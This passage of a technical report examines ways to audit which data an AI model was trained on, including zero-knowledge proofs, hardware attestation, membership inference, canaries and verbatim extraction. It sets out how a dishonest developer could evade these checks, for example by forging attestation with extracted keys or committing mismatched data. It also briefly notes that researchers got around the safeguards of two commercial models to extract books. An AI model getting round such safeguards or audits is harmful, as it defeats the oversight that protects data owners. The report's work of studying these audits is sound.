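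### What ZKPROV proves

*ZKPROV* promises more. It describes a way for a hospital to sign a record of its dataset, and for a company to fine-tune a model on the data and attach a proof to each answer the model gives. The paper claims a statistical guarantee that only a model exposed to the authorised data could have ended up with these weights. The proof has four parts:

- The hospital signed the dataset record.
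- The company correctly calculated a fingerprint of the changes in the weights, using numbers derived from its commitments to that record and signature.
- Those changes equal the fine-tuned weights minus the original ones.
- The proof belongs to this question and this answer.

None of these parts contains the fine-tuning itself. Suppose a model has only two weights and the numbers for the fingerprint are 2 and 5. If honest training changes the weights by 3 and −1, the fingerprint is 3 × 2 − 1 × 5 = 1. If the company trains on stolen records instead and the weights change by 1 and 1, the fingerprint is 7. The company can commit to 7, prove that it calculated the fingerprint correctly and attach the hospital's genuine signature, and all four parts would still be valid.

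The paper's formal definition of soundness does not exclude this, because it counts a proof as forged only if the dataset record in it was never signed. ZKPROV therefore ties a model to an authorised dataset without proving that anyone trained the model on it. The paper suggests combining it with Kaizen to prove the training as well, but that would bring back the computation that ZKPROV was designed to avoid. ZKPROV's own proving time is also unclear, since the paper gives about 1.5 seconds in one table and 122 seconds in another.

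### Comparing two hidden datasets

Sharma, in a master's thesis at TU Delft, considers a dispute in which both sides have data to protect. A bank suspects that a financial technology company trained a credit-scoring model on stolen customer records. The bank would normally have to show the auditor those records to prove it, which could breach the GDPR's limits on using personal data for a new purpose. Sharma's protocol lets the auditor compare the two datasets without seeing either:

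1. Before the training, the bank commits to its customer records and publishes the commitment.
2. The company commits to its training data in two ways, column by column for the proof of training and customer by customer for the comparison.
3. The company proves that it carried out each training step correctly.
4. For each of the company's records, the bank proves either that the record is in its own dataset or that it is not.
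5. The auditor checks both sets of proofs.

The protocol covers linear and logistic regression, which multiply each feature of a customer, such as income, by a weight and add up the results. Logistic regression converts the total into a probability using a curve that a proof system cannot handle directly, so Sharma approximates the curve with 1/2 + *x*/4 − *x*³/48. For a total of 1, this gives 0.729 instead of 0.731. The formula is safe only for totals fairly close to zero. At 5 it gives −0.85 instead of 0.99, although Sharma says the error stays below 0.03 for totals between −5 and 5.

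With 256 records and 23 features, the company needed about 3 seconds to prove a step, and the auditor needed about half a second to check it. Proving time grows in proportion to the number of records, so proving each step would take about three and a half hours with the 1,048,576 records in the hospital case. In tests where between 5% and 100% of the training records came from the bank, the auditor identified all of them and made no false matches. Sharma did not test any forged proofs.

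A dishonest company has two ways to avoid detection. Its two commitments need not cover the same data, so it could train on the stolen records and submit other records for the comparison. Sharma describes this attack and makes preventing it the top priority for future work. The company could also change one value in each stolen record before training. The comparison finds only exact matches, so the bank would truthfully prove that the altered records were not in its dataset.

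An older technique, *private set intersection*, compares hidden lists much faster. Two parties each enter a private list and learn only which items appear on both. According to Sharma, current versions can compare lists of a million items in under six seconds. The hospitals could use this technique to search the developer's list for the 12,000 patients who withdrew. But they would have to trust the developer to enter the list it actually trained on, and they would have no evidence to show a court afterwards. In one variant, a judge certifies a party's list first, but the comparison still produces no certificate that an outsider can check.

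Private set intersection is a special case of *multi-party computation*, in which several parties jointly calculate a result without revealing their inputs to one another. In principle, they could repeat an entire training run this way. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that doing so for a small eight-layer network, with protection against cheating, might require the parties to exchange 5 petabytes of data and cost $450,000 in network fees. All the parties would also have to take part at the same time. A zero-knowledge proof is slower than private set intersection, but a regulator can still check it a year later.

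### Could it work for the largest models?

In a June 2026 paper, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving the training of a frontier model, one of the largest and most capable, would multiply the computing required by about 500,000. If the cost rose in proportion, a $100 million training run would become a $50 trillion one. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept this estimate for existing methods but argue that a different design would add only about 2% to 10% to the cost of training. They think a working proof of concept is possible in about 36 months.

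Most of the saving comes from proving random samples instead of everything. After the developer has committed to its data, its starting weights and a private description of the model, the process would work as follows:

1. At every training step, the developer's processors hash six sets of intermediate numbers from each layer and publish the results. A device belonging to the auditor also hashes the traffic between the machines, so that the developer cannot invent a run that never took place.
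2. The auditor signs the end of this record, and only then reveals the random choice of steps to check.
3. The developer repeats a chosen step on its own processors and passes the intermediate numbers to a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces the proof.
4. The virtual machine confirms that the numbers match the published hashes, then checks a random sample of the calculations that connect them.

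The virtual machine would check the same arithmetic the processors perform, including rounding, so the developer would not have to convert the model to whole numbers first. Most of the estimated cost comes from making the processors give identical results each time. The researchers estimate this at $1.6 million to $8.2 million for a $100 million run of a 405-billion-parameter model, plus $0.5 million to $1.5 million for hashing.

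The figures of 500,000 times and 2% to 10% do not measure the same thing. The larger one concerns methods that prove every operation. The smaller one counts only the extra work during training and leaves out the cost of producing the proofs. Several parts of the design are also unmeasured or missing:

- *Scale*: the researchers have not run the design at 405 billion parameters. They measured the cost of identical results on a model with 7 billion parameters and eight processors.
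- *Hashing*: the method they describe slows training by 1.6% to 3.3%. The estimate of 0.5% to 1.5% assumes better software.
- *Layers split across processors*: with current software, making this kind of training repeatable reduces communication speed by 64% to 89%. They propose a replacement but have only a design for it.
- *Network traffic*: nobody has worked out how to match the numbers in the model to the data that the auditor's device records. They call this the central open engineering problem.
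- *Types of training*: the design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.
- *Traffic inside a machine*: the auditor's device cannot observe data that passes between processors in the same machine.

The missing types of training are a serious gap, because the paper lists mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 among today's frontier models and says that reinforcement learning is increasingly important to what such models can do. It sets out 13 open problems in all, so 36 months looks optimistic.

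Even a finished version would share replay's weakness when the auditor is looking for a few records, because a small random sample could easily miss the steps that used them. The auditor could ask for many more checks than in a replay, since no patient's record would be exposed, but the developer would have to pay for each proof. The design is better suited to claims about the whole run, such as how much computing it used, which is its first intended use.

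### What a valid proof leaves open

A court in another country could check one of these proofs in under a second, without trusting the auditor or asking the developer for more. It would still have to trust the cryptography and the software that turned the training into equations. Some proof systems also depend on a one-time setup, and anyone who keeps the secret numbers from it can forge proofs. ZkAudit can use a public setup with more than 75 participants, which is secure if at least one of them was honest. Sharma's prototype generates its setup from fixed text, which is fine for timing experiments but not for a real dispute.

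The court would also need evidence that the committed data was genuine. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) points out that existing work on proofs of training assumes the dataset is authentic and does not try to stop a developer from forging it. To support the origin claim, the developer would have to prove that each training record belongs to a delivery that one of the hospitals signed. The permission claim would still depend on contracts and consent forms.

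The wording of the question matters more than in other audits, because the auditor cannot look at the data and notice that something is wrong. A proof that no withdrawn patient's code appears would still be valid if the developer had changed the codes, so the audit function should compare dates and diagnoses as well as codes. The answer can also reveal private information. If the auditor asks about one named patient, a "yes" reveals that she attended one of the hospitals, so it is better to ask a single question about all 12,000 patients.

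The proof covers only the training between its starting and finishing points. As with replay, the developer must rule out earlier training, which it can do by proving that it generated the starting weights from a public random number. If it starts from a public model instead, it can claim completeness only for its own training.

Any training after the proof changes the weights, so they no longer match the commitment. A hospital without its own copy of the model could ask for a proof that a particular answer came from the committed weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that zkLLM, a system for such proofs, takes just under 15 minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model. That is too slow for every consultation but would be practical for spot checks.

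## What does training inside confidential computing hardware prove?

Zero-knowledge proofs work on any computer but are still too slow for training large models. Confidential computing is much faster. The developer trains the model in a protected part of the hardware, which keeps the data encrypted and signs a report on the software that ran there. Anyone relying on that report must trust the chip's manufacturer and, as researchers found in 2025, whoever has physical control of the machine.

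### The protected area

The owner of a computer can normally read or change anything in its memory. In confidential computing, the main processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts its memory with keys that the owner is not supposed to be able to obtain. The machine's operating system and the cloud company's staff can stop the program inside, but they cannot read its data. A "trusted research environment", despite the similar name, is a facility with staff and rules.

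Early protected areas had too little memory for most AI work. Newer ones, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, can hold a whole virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software. NVIDIA's H100 and later data-centre graphics processors can join the protected area, and they encrypt the data they exchange with the main processor.

*Attestation* lets someone elsewhere check what is running inside. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, describe how it works on Intel's hardware:

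1. When the protected machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software loaded into it.
2. The software later requests a report. The processor writes the launch hash into the report, adds a short field that the software fills in, and attaches a code that only this chip can compute.
3. A separate protected program from Intel checks the code and signs the report with a secret key.
4. If the job uses a graphics processor, that processor produces its own report on its firmware and settings, and the software includes it in the evidence.

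Anyone can check these signatures using certificates from the chip makers, which link the signatures to genuine chips. The checker also compares the launch hash with the hash of the expected software. A random number in the request prevents the developer from reusing an old report.

The launch hash covers the software but not the data it reads afterwards. If the developer in the hospital case ran the same training program once on the declared records and once on stolen ones, the launch hash would be identical. A developer that says only that it trained its model "in a confidential computing environment" has therefore given no evidence about provenance. To provide that evidence, the training software has to hash the data and put the result in the field it controls. *Laminator* (2024) was the first framework to tie a model to its training data and settings in this way, but it ran entirely on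 the main processor, which is too slow for large language models.

### Binding the data to the model

Chantasantitam and colleagues extended the method to language models and graphics processors. With a system like theirs, an audit of the hospital case could proceed as follows:

1. The auditor reads the training code, approves it and records its launch hash.
2. The developer loads the code into a protected area, and the auditor checks the launch hash in a signed report.
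3. The code hashes the training records as it reads them, along with the settings and the starting model, if there is one.
4. When training ends, the code hashes the finished model.
5. The code puts all these hashes into a final report, and the hardware signs it.

The final report links the code, the dataset and the model. A court could compare the dataset hash with the commitment the developer published before training, and a hospital could compare the model hash with the hash of its installed copy.

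The third step is difficult because a large dataset usually stays on a disk outside the protected area. A developer that controls the disk could present clean files for hashing, then replace them with others before training. The code must therefore hash each record as it reads it for training. But training programs usually read records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would give a different result for each order.

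Chantasantitam and colleagues solve this with a *multiset hash*, which does not depend on order. The code converts each record into a large number, multiplies the numbers together, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime *q*:

*H* = *h*(*r*₁) × *h*(*r*₂) × … × *h*(*r*ₙ) mod *q*

Suppose the prime is 101 and three records convert to 7, 12 and 30. Their product is 2,520, which leaves a remainder of 96 when divided by 101, whatever order the code multiplies them in. If the developer adds a fourth record that converts to 5, the remainder becomes 76. The real system uses a 2,048-bit prime, which has more than 600 digits. It also hashes each record together with its position number, so that the disk's owner cannot supply one record when the code requested another.

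This took about 2.4 milliseconds per record in their tests. At that rate, one pass through the 1,048,576 records in the hospital case would take about 42 minutes longer. When the researchers trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on a collection of books, hashing added 24 minutes to a run of 6 hours and 41 minutes. If the whole dataset fitted into protected memory, the code could hash it once at the start, which added only about three seconds. These figures exclude the extra time needed to run in the protected area.

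The multiset hash covers every record in every step, which is especially useful for finding a few forbidden ones. Replaying 100 training steps could easily miss one withdrawn patient's record, but training on that record would change the dataset hash. This holds only if the approved code has no other source of data. If the code could open an unlisted file or fetch web pages, the developer could train on them and still get the expected hash. The auditor should look for every route by which data could enter, and should be suspicious of code that needs a network connection during training.

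The developer can use the same method when it cleans the data. The signed report then contains one hash of the files before conversion and another of the files afterwards, and the launch hash identifies the conversion code. This addresses a gap that Balan and colleagues identified in 2025. Hashing each record separately made preparing a sample of the books take about 60% longer, but a developer has to do it only once for each dataset.

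### Attestable Audits

Some audits need data from two parties that do not trust each other. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system for this situation, in which an AI developer wants to keep its model secret and an auditor wants to keep its test questions secret. It has three stages:

- *Preparation*: if the model is too large for the protected area, the developer can compress it inside one. A signed report links the compressed version to the original.
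- *Audit*: the protected area creates an encryption key, and a signed report shows that the key came from approved software. The developer uses the key to send its model, and the auditor uses it to send the test. The software runs the test and releases a single result, with a report that binds it to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The report goes into a public log.
- *Use*: a customer's question goes to the model in a protected area, and the answer comes back with a report showing that it came from the audited model.

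The researchers ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarising text and responding to toxic prompts. The protected model cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 without protection on a similar main processor and $0.12 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor. The protected run was therefore about 48 times as expensive as the graphics processor run. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the unprotected main processor with the graphics processor. Protection roughly doubled the cost, and most of the remaining increase came from running without a graphics processor.

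The design would work at least as well for searching training data as for running a benchmark. In the hospital case, the hospitals would send their encrypted list of 12,000 withdrawn patients and the developer would send its encrypted training files. Approved code would compare them and release only "none" or "at least one". Neither side would see the other's data, and unlike private set intersection, the search would leave a signed report that a court could check later. The search would also avoid the main cause of the high cost, because comparing record codes does not need a graphics processor.

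The developer could still load the wrong files. To detect this, the search code should hash the files it receives, so that anyone can compare that hash with the one in the training report. The two hashes may not be directly comparable, since the search might use an ordinary hash and the training code a multiset hash. Chantasantitam and colleagues address this by having the protected area compute both hashes from the same data and sign a report that they correspond.

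### Spot-checking ordinary graphics processors

Many data centres still use graphics processors without a protected area, such as NVIDIA's A100. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) keeps only a small part of the work in a protected main processor and uses it to check an ordinary graphics processor. The method aims to prove that a company added the noise that differential privacy requires, since leaving it out would make the model more accurate.

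At each step, the graphics processor calculates how a batch of records should change the model and submits the result. The protected processor waits for that result before deciding at random whether to check it, with a probability of 10%. To check a result, it repeats the calculation in the background while training continues. The protected processor also chooses the batches, adds the noise and keeps the official copy of the model. This setup added 4.4% to 14.9% to the training time on language tasks, whereas training entirely on the protected processor took at least eight times as long as ordinary training.

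The two processors round numbers differently, so the checker has to allow small differences. To stop a cheat from accumulating many, the protected processor keeps a running total of the differences it finds and ends training if the total becomes too large.

If the graphics processor submits clearly false results in *m* steps, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9ᵐ. For 50 false steps, this is 99.5%. Ge and colleagues accept that fewer false steps might go unnoticed because, in their experiments, cheating in fewer than 50 steps did little to improve the model. That is a reasonable argument if the developer is a company seeking better accuracy, but it does not help a patient who has withdrawn. A developer that trained on undeclared records in 12 steps would have about a 28% chance of going undetected, and one that did so in a single step would have a 90% chance.

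For a provenance audit, the protected processor would also have to hash the dataset it checks against. The method has so far run on only one graphics processor, with models much smaller than today's leading ones. It would be a useful compromise for a developer who has older equipment and claims to have used mostly the declared data, but verifying a claim to have used only that data requires full protection.

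### How much slower is protected training?

The largest slowdown from full protection comes from communication between graphics processors. Each processor calculates at almost its normal speed, but training a large model requires several, and they must encrypt everything they send one another.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same jobs with confidential computing on and off, on one machine with eight NVIDIA B200s. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger slowdowns on the earlier H100 generation.

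| | Asad and Grunseid | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics processors | Eight B200s | Four, of the H100 generation |
| Encryption between them | Built into the hardware | Imitated with the researchers' own software |
| Models | Language models with 41 and about 43 billion parameters | Image classifiers, BERT and GPT-2 |
| Protected training time | 10% to 13% longer, or 24% longer in one 8-bit format | 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times for the largest GPT-2 |
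| After tuning | Not applicable | 3.03 times as long for the largest GPT-2 |

Lee and colleagues had to imitate the encryption because NVIDIA had not released the drivers for using several H100s in one protected machine. Their imitation came within 16% of the real system's running time on a single H100, but they could not check it on several. The B200's built-in encryption reduced link speed by only about 10% to 18%.

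The size of the messages also made a large difference. The software in the H100 study sent many small packets, and the processors had to encrypt and check each one. With *n* processors and *k* exchanges per training step, this takes 4 × *k* × (*n* − 1) operations. The largest GPT-2 made 142 exchanges per step, so four processors needed 1,704 operations. The model also trained on only one example per processor at a time, so the processors did little calculation relative to the amount of encryption. Bundling the packets produced most of the improvement in the last row of the table.

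The B200 figures are therefore a better guide to the overhead a developer would face now. However, Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing firm, so somebody without a commercial interest should repeat the measurements. They also found that answering questions with a finished model was only 1% to 3% slower when well configured, but 30% to 40% slower with standard software settings.

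Neither study measured training across several machines, which the largest models require. Asad and Grunseid explain that a protected graphics processor cannot send data directly to the network and must pass it through the main processors on both sides, over a slower encrypted path. The overhead for a frontier model could therefore be well above 13%. They also left out the time needed to start the protected machine and produce the signed reports, but Chantasantitam and colleagues found that the reports took only about a second with one H100.

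### Who has custody of the machine?

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2025) showed that people with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could obtain its attestation keys, so a dishonest operator who holds the machine could forge attestation reports. The findings applied to the latest Intel and AMD products, and SecurityWeek reported that they also undermined the attestation of NVIDIA's graphics processors. The Hacker News (2025) reported that there was no evidence at the time that anyone had used the attack outside research.

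The chip makers do not regard this as a fault in their products. Intel's announcement about the research, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats that its protection does not cover physical attacks of this type. The Hacker News reported that AMD takes the same position and does not plan a fix. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that such hardware is supposed to withstand physical access. According to Chuang and colleagues, the disagreement arises because the makers designed these chips for data centres and rely on the operator for physical security, whereas many customers buy them to avoid trusting the operator.

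The problem is more serious for a provenance audit than for most other uses. A bank that rents a protected server mainly worries about the cloud company, which has little reason to attack its own customers. In an audit, the suspect is the developer. If it trains the model in its own building, it has a motive to forge a report and unlimited unsupervised access to the machine. Before these findings, Schnabl and colleagues had said their design would resist physical attackers. Chantasantitam and colleagues explicitly exclude physical attackers, although they used a software tool to verify the logic of the rest of their protocol.

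The simplest remedy is to have someone else hold the machine. In the hospital case, the operator of a trusted research environment would be a natural choice because it may already hold the patients' records. A cloud company could also do it, unless it develops AI models itself or owns part of the developer. The auditor would still need evidence that the report came from that machine. Chuang and colleagues say that some users of confidential computing now verify that a machine is in a secure data centre, or accept reports only from processors on an approved list.

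If the developer insists on using its own building, the auditor could inspect the machine before training, record each processor's identity, seal the case and check the seals afterwards. Cameras or a guard would make the evidence more convincing. But a court in another country would then have to trust the inspector as well as the chip maker, and the evidence would again depend partly on human testimony.

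Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on hardware from several makers, so that people can choose which report to believe. This works well for a search, because the answer should be the same on any hardware. It is harder for training, because two runs on different chips seldom give identical weights, so the two reports would identify different models. The data could also leak from the second machine. Using two makers helps little if both machines are in the developer's building, because the 2025 findings affected both Intel and AMD. It would be better for someone other than the developer to keep the second machine.

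A public log adds some protection against later forgery. If the developer registers its training report on the day training ends, someone who obtains the machine's keys two years later cannot backdate a different report. The log does not help if the developer already had the keys during training.

### Genuine records and a known starting point

Anyone, including a foreign regulator who was not present, can check a signed report without asking the developer for anything more. The regulator has to trust the makers of the CPU and GPU and whoever had custody of the machine. Unless the developer publishes the training code, the regulator also has to trust the auditor's reading of it. Intel, AMD, NVIDIA and Amazon are all American companies, which may matter to a regulator elsewhere.

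The report does not show whether the records were genuine, because the hardware would also sign a report for training on invented patients. The approved code can reduce this problem by checking the hospitals' signatures and rejecting any record outside a signed delivery. It could also reject every record named in a withdrawal notice. The report would then support the origin claim to the extent that auditors trust the hospitals, but it would not support the permission claim.

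As with replay and zero-knowledge proofs, the completeness claim also depends on where the training started. The approved code can generate random starting weights itself. If the developer started from an existing model instead, the report from Chantasantitam and colleagues' system includes that model's hash but does not show what its maker trained it on. An auditor would also need signed reports for that earlier training and any before it, back to random starting weights. Few published models are likely to have all of these reports.

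The model can also change after the final report. A hospital that uses the model through the developer's website can ask the developer to run it in a protected area that signs a report on its answers. In Chantasantitam and colleagues' tests with three language models, this added 17 to 29 seconds to a session of 50 questions. That delay is short enough for everyday use, unlike the time needed for a zero-knowledge proof of each answer.

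## Can tests on the finished model expose undeclared data?

Most other methods examine only what the developer recorded or handed over, so they can miss training data that it never declared. Tests on the finished model don't depend on the developer's list. A novelist with her own book, or a hospital with its own records, can query the model for signs that it learned from them. These tests are therefore one of the few independent checks on the developer's claim that its list is complete.

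### How membership inference works

Membership inference relies on the same effect as the memorisation test on checkpoints: a language model predicts a passage better after training on it. However, the auditor needs only the final model. In the simplest form, the auditor measures the model's loss on a passage and concludes that the passage was in the training data if the loss is below a threshold.

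Some passages are easy to predict even for a model that did not train on them. For example, a model may predict a new tenancy agreement well because it trained on thousands like it. The auditor therefore needs a comparison, such as a second model that did not train on the passage, or similar passages that the first model cannot have trained on, and a poor comparison can make the result meaningless.

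### The O'Reilly books

*Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) tested whether OpenAI had trained its models on technical books from O'Reilly Media. The publisher puts parts of each book online as free previews and keeps the rest behind a paywall. The researchers divided 34 books into 13,962 paragraphs and used them to write multiple-choice questions. Each question mixed a genuine paragraph with three paraphrases written by another AI model, and the model being tested had to pick the genuine one. It saw each set of options in all 24 possible orders, so a habit of answering "A" could not affect the score.

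GPT-4o chose correctly 78% of the time even for books published after its training data ended, so a high score alone was weak evidence that it had trained on a book. The researchers therefore compared its scores on older books, which OpenAI could have used, with its scores on newer books, which OpenAI could not have used. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen older book scores higher than a randomly chosen newer one. A value of 0.5 means no difference. The table gives the results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

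| Model | Paywalled text | Free previews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.82 (0.60–0.96) | 0.64 (0.36–0.93) |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.56 (0.28–0.83) | 0.55 (0.20–0.84) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.54 (0.28–0.77) | 0.64 (0.39–0.86) |

Rosenblat and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-4o on the paywalled text. They noted that LibGen, a pirate library, held all the books, but said that some excerpts might have reached OpenAI through users' questions. They called the finding preliminary because the sample was small. GPT-4o's score compares 19 older books with only five newer ones. Tim O'Reilly, one of the authors, has an interest in the result because his company published the books.

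A model might do better on older books because it is more familiar with the language and topics of that period. To check for this, the researchers included GPT-4o Mini, whose training data ended at the same time as GPT-4o's. They reasoned that if dates explained GPT-4o's score, the smaller model should have scored well too. This check is sensible but not decisive. The researchers accept that a smaller model may remember less of what it read, and it may also be worse at using clues about a text's age.

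### Why the error rate is unknown

A court would want to know such a test's false positive rate, which is how often it gives a positive result for a model that was not trained on the disputed text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can measure this rate for a commercial model. Measuring it would require training the same model many times without the disputed text and counting how often the test was still positive. Outsiders do not know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and could not afford the training anyway.

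Researchers usually estimate the false positive rate by running the test on other texts, but that estimate can differ from the rate for the disputed text. Suppose a model trained without the disputed novel would still predict it well in half of all possible training runs, but would never predict any of the comparison novels well. The true false positive rate for the disputed novel is 50%, but testing the comparison novels would give an estimate of zero.

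Differences in date cause a more common error. A newspaper might suspect a developer of training on its 2022 articles when the developer never used them. The model's training data ended in 2023, so the newspaper uses its 2024 articles for comparison. A threshold flags 90% of the 2022 articles and only 5% of the 2024 ones, so the newspaper reports a false positive rate of 5%. But the model learned about the events of 2022 from other websites, which made any article about them easier to predict. The actual false positive rate for the 2022 articles is 90%, since none of them were in the training data.

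The newspaper could reduce this problem by comparing articles from just before and just after the cutoff. But then it could test only articles from around that date, and the developer may have last visited its website a year earlier. The published cutoff may also be inaccurate.

Another proposal is to compare a published work with its unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that publishing a work changes the rest of the internet. Even if J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, and "Leo Osborne" had been as likely as "Harry Potter", a model that wasn't trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to the "Harry Potter" version, because its training data would include reviews, fan sites and encyclopaedia entries about him.

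Near-duplicates cause similar errors. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, took 200 news articles that had appeared elsewhere in slightly different versions and fine-tuned 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models on only the other versions. A test calibrated to a 1% false positive rate wrongly identified 99.7% of the excluded articles as training data. In the hospital case, a positive result for one patient might come from another patient's nearly identical record.

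### Canaries

Zhang and colleagues recommend three kinds of evidence that avoid these problems. One comes from a *canary*, a random string that the data's owner inserts before publishing the data, for example in the hidden code of a web page.

Suppose a publisher makes a list of 1,000 random strings, picks one by lottery and puts it on its website. It keeps the other 999 private. After the developer releases a model, the publisher measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them, with the lowest loss first. If the developer did not train on the published string, the model has no connection with the lottery, and the string is equally likely to have any rank. The chance that it comes first is 1 in 1,000. More generally, if the publisher counts any of the top *k* places as a positive result and there are *N* strings, then

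false positive rate ≤ *k*/*N*

A place in the top ten would therefore be weaker evidence, with a false positive rate of up to 1%. The calculation requires no knowledge of the training data and no second model, but the string must be chosen at random and must not influence anything else the developer collects. The publisher should also report every test it runs. If it tried 20 canaries on an innocent developer's model, the chance of at least one coming first would be about 2%.

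A third party would need evidence that the publisher chose the string before seeing the model's scores. The publisher could provide this by committing to the whole list and the chosen string in a public log before putting the string online.

The main weakness of canaries is that a model may not memorize them. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) studied random strings already in the training data of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, and could reliably detect those that occurred at least 90 times. A publisher should therefore put the same canary on many pages, although this would probably make it easier for a developer's filters to find and remove.

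### Watermarked text

A watermark spreads the random signal throughout the text. The owner uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, then rewrites the text to use slightly more green words. A model trained on enough of this text also comes to favor green words. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a passage contains 28 green tokens, when about nine would be expected by chance. The probability of this happening by chance is 7 in 100 trillion. They report that such tests can work when only 5% of the training text is watermarked. That is a small share of a fine-tuning dataset, but one publisher is likely to contribute a far smaller share of the text used in a large language model's initial training.

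*STAMP Your Content* (2025) reports using watermarked rephrasings to detect paper abstracts and blog posts in a model's initial training data. Most of the authors who reviewed the rephrasings found them acceptable, but rewording can introduce errors, so a hospital could not let software reword a patient's diagnosis. It could instead plant canaries in invented patients' records, if it told honest users which records to ignore.

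### Extracting long passages

The third kind of evidence is a long passage that the model reproduces word for word. If the tester tries *P* prompts and each has *U* equally plausible continuations, the chance that a model produces the right one by luck is at most about *P*/*U*. A 50-token passage with only two equally plausible choices at each token would have 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion, possible versions. Even after a million prompts, the chance of a lucky match would be about one in a billion. This reasoning fails if the text is predictable, since any model can continue "1 2 3 4", or if the tester includes the answer in the prompt.

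Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract books from four commercial models. They obtained 95.8% of the text of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They first had to get around the safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1. They tested eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts produced 10% or less of the text. Some of these books may have been in the training data too, so a failed extraction is poor evidence that a developer left a book out.

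Even a successful extraction does not show which file the model learned from. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) found 50-token sequences that their models could complete word for word. They deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained new models from scratch, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. The new models could still complete about 40% of the deleted sequences. With a stricter filter that also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. Most of the sequences that the models could still complete had near-copies elsewhere in the data or followed a simple pattern.

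The sequences in that experiment were only two or three sentences long. Luck or a simple pattern could not explain extracting 95.8% of a novel, so the developer must have trained on its text in some form. But extraction cannot show whether the model learned the text from a purchased copy, a pirated copy or many long quotations.

### Testing a whole collection

Weak evidence about single documents can add up. In *dataset inference*, the auditor tests many documents from one source together to assess whether the developer trained on them.

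*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps. The researchers used OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with one billion parameters, whose makers had published the training data and its exact order. They assembled 7,814 pairs of similar documents and picked one document from each pair at random. They then repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the model's initial training, replacing a small part of the data with the picked documents. The original model was a near-perfect comparison because the rest of its training data was the same.

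Their main results concern 4,832 pairs in which the model saw the winning document once and had not seen either document before. In 85.4% of pairs, training improved the model's predictions more for the winning document than for its partner. The average effect was clear, but the scores varied so much that a test with 1% false positives found only 3.8% of the documents used. A better statistic raised this to 8.8%. Setting a separate threshold for each type of document raised it to 31.4%, mainly because short posts from question-and-answer websites were easier to detect.

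Testing documents together worked much better than testing them one at a time. With 13 matched pairs, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting the training and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Outsiders would not have as good a comparison model as the one used in this test. When the researchers used an earlier published version of OLMo instead, the test needed 87 pairs. Tests with no comparison model did little better than chance on single documents.

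The choice of comparison documents still matters as much as Zhang and colleagues warned. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 scientific papers that the model had not trained on with posts from a question-and-answer site. In more than 99.9% of trials, the test falsely indicated that the model had trained on the papers. The model had trained on other scientific papers, which made all such papers easier to predict. Adding more documents does not remove this kind of error.

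In the hospital case, an auditor could test the 12,000 withdrawn patients' records as a collection if the model were a language model and the auditor could see its probabilities. But patients who withdraw may be younger or healthier than those who stay, and the auditor could mistake this difference for evidence that the model was trained on their records. To avoid this, the auditor would need to pair each withdrawn patient with a similar one whose record had never left the hospital. Even then, the test would probably not detect training on only three of the 12,000 records.

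Many companies keep their models' probabilities secret, so other researchers have tried to make dataset inference work without them. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) uses only a model's text output. The method fine-tunes the model on part of the suspected dataset and measures how much its answers change, which tends to be more for data the model was already trained on. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) also relies on the model's text, but its method fails if the developer used less than half of the dataset.

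### Using the order of the data

Models also tend to remember recent training data better than older data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test whether one model descends from another. The original model's developer must have shuffled the training data at random and kept a record of the order. The developer then checks whether the suspect model assigns higher probabilities to the texts that came later. If the suspect model is unrelated, any correlation with the order is due to chance, and the researchers can calculate exactly how unlikely a correlation that strong would be.

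The researchers tested more than 40 models that people had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, a correlation that strong would occur by chance at most about once in 100 million times.

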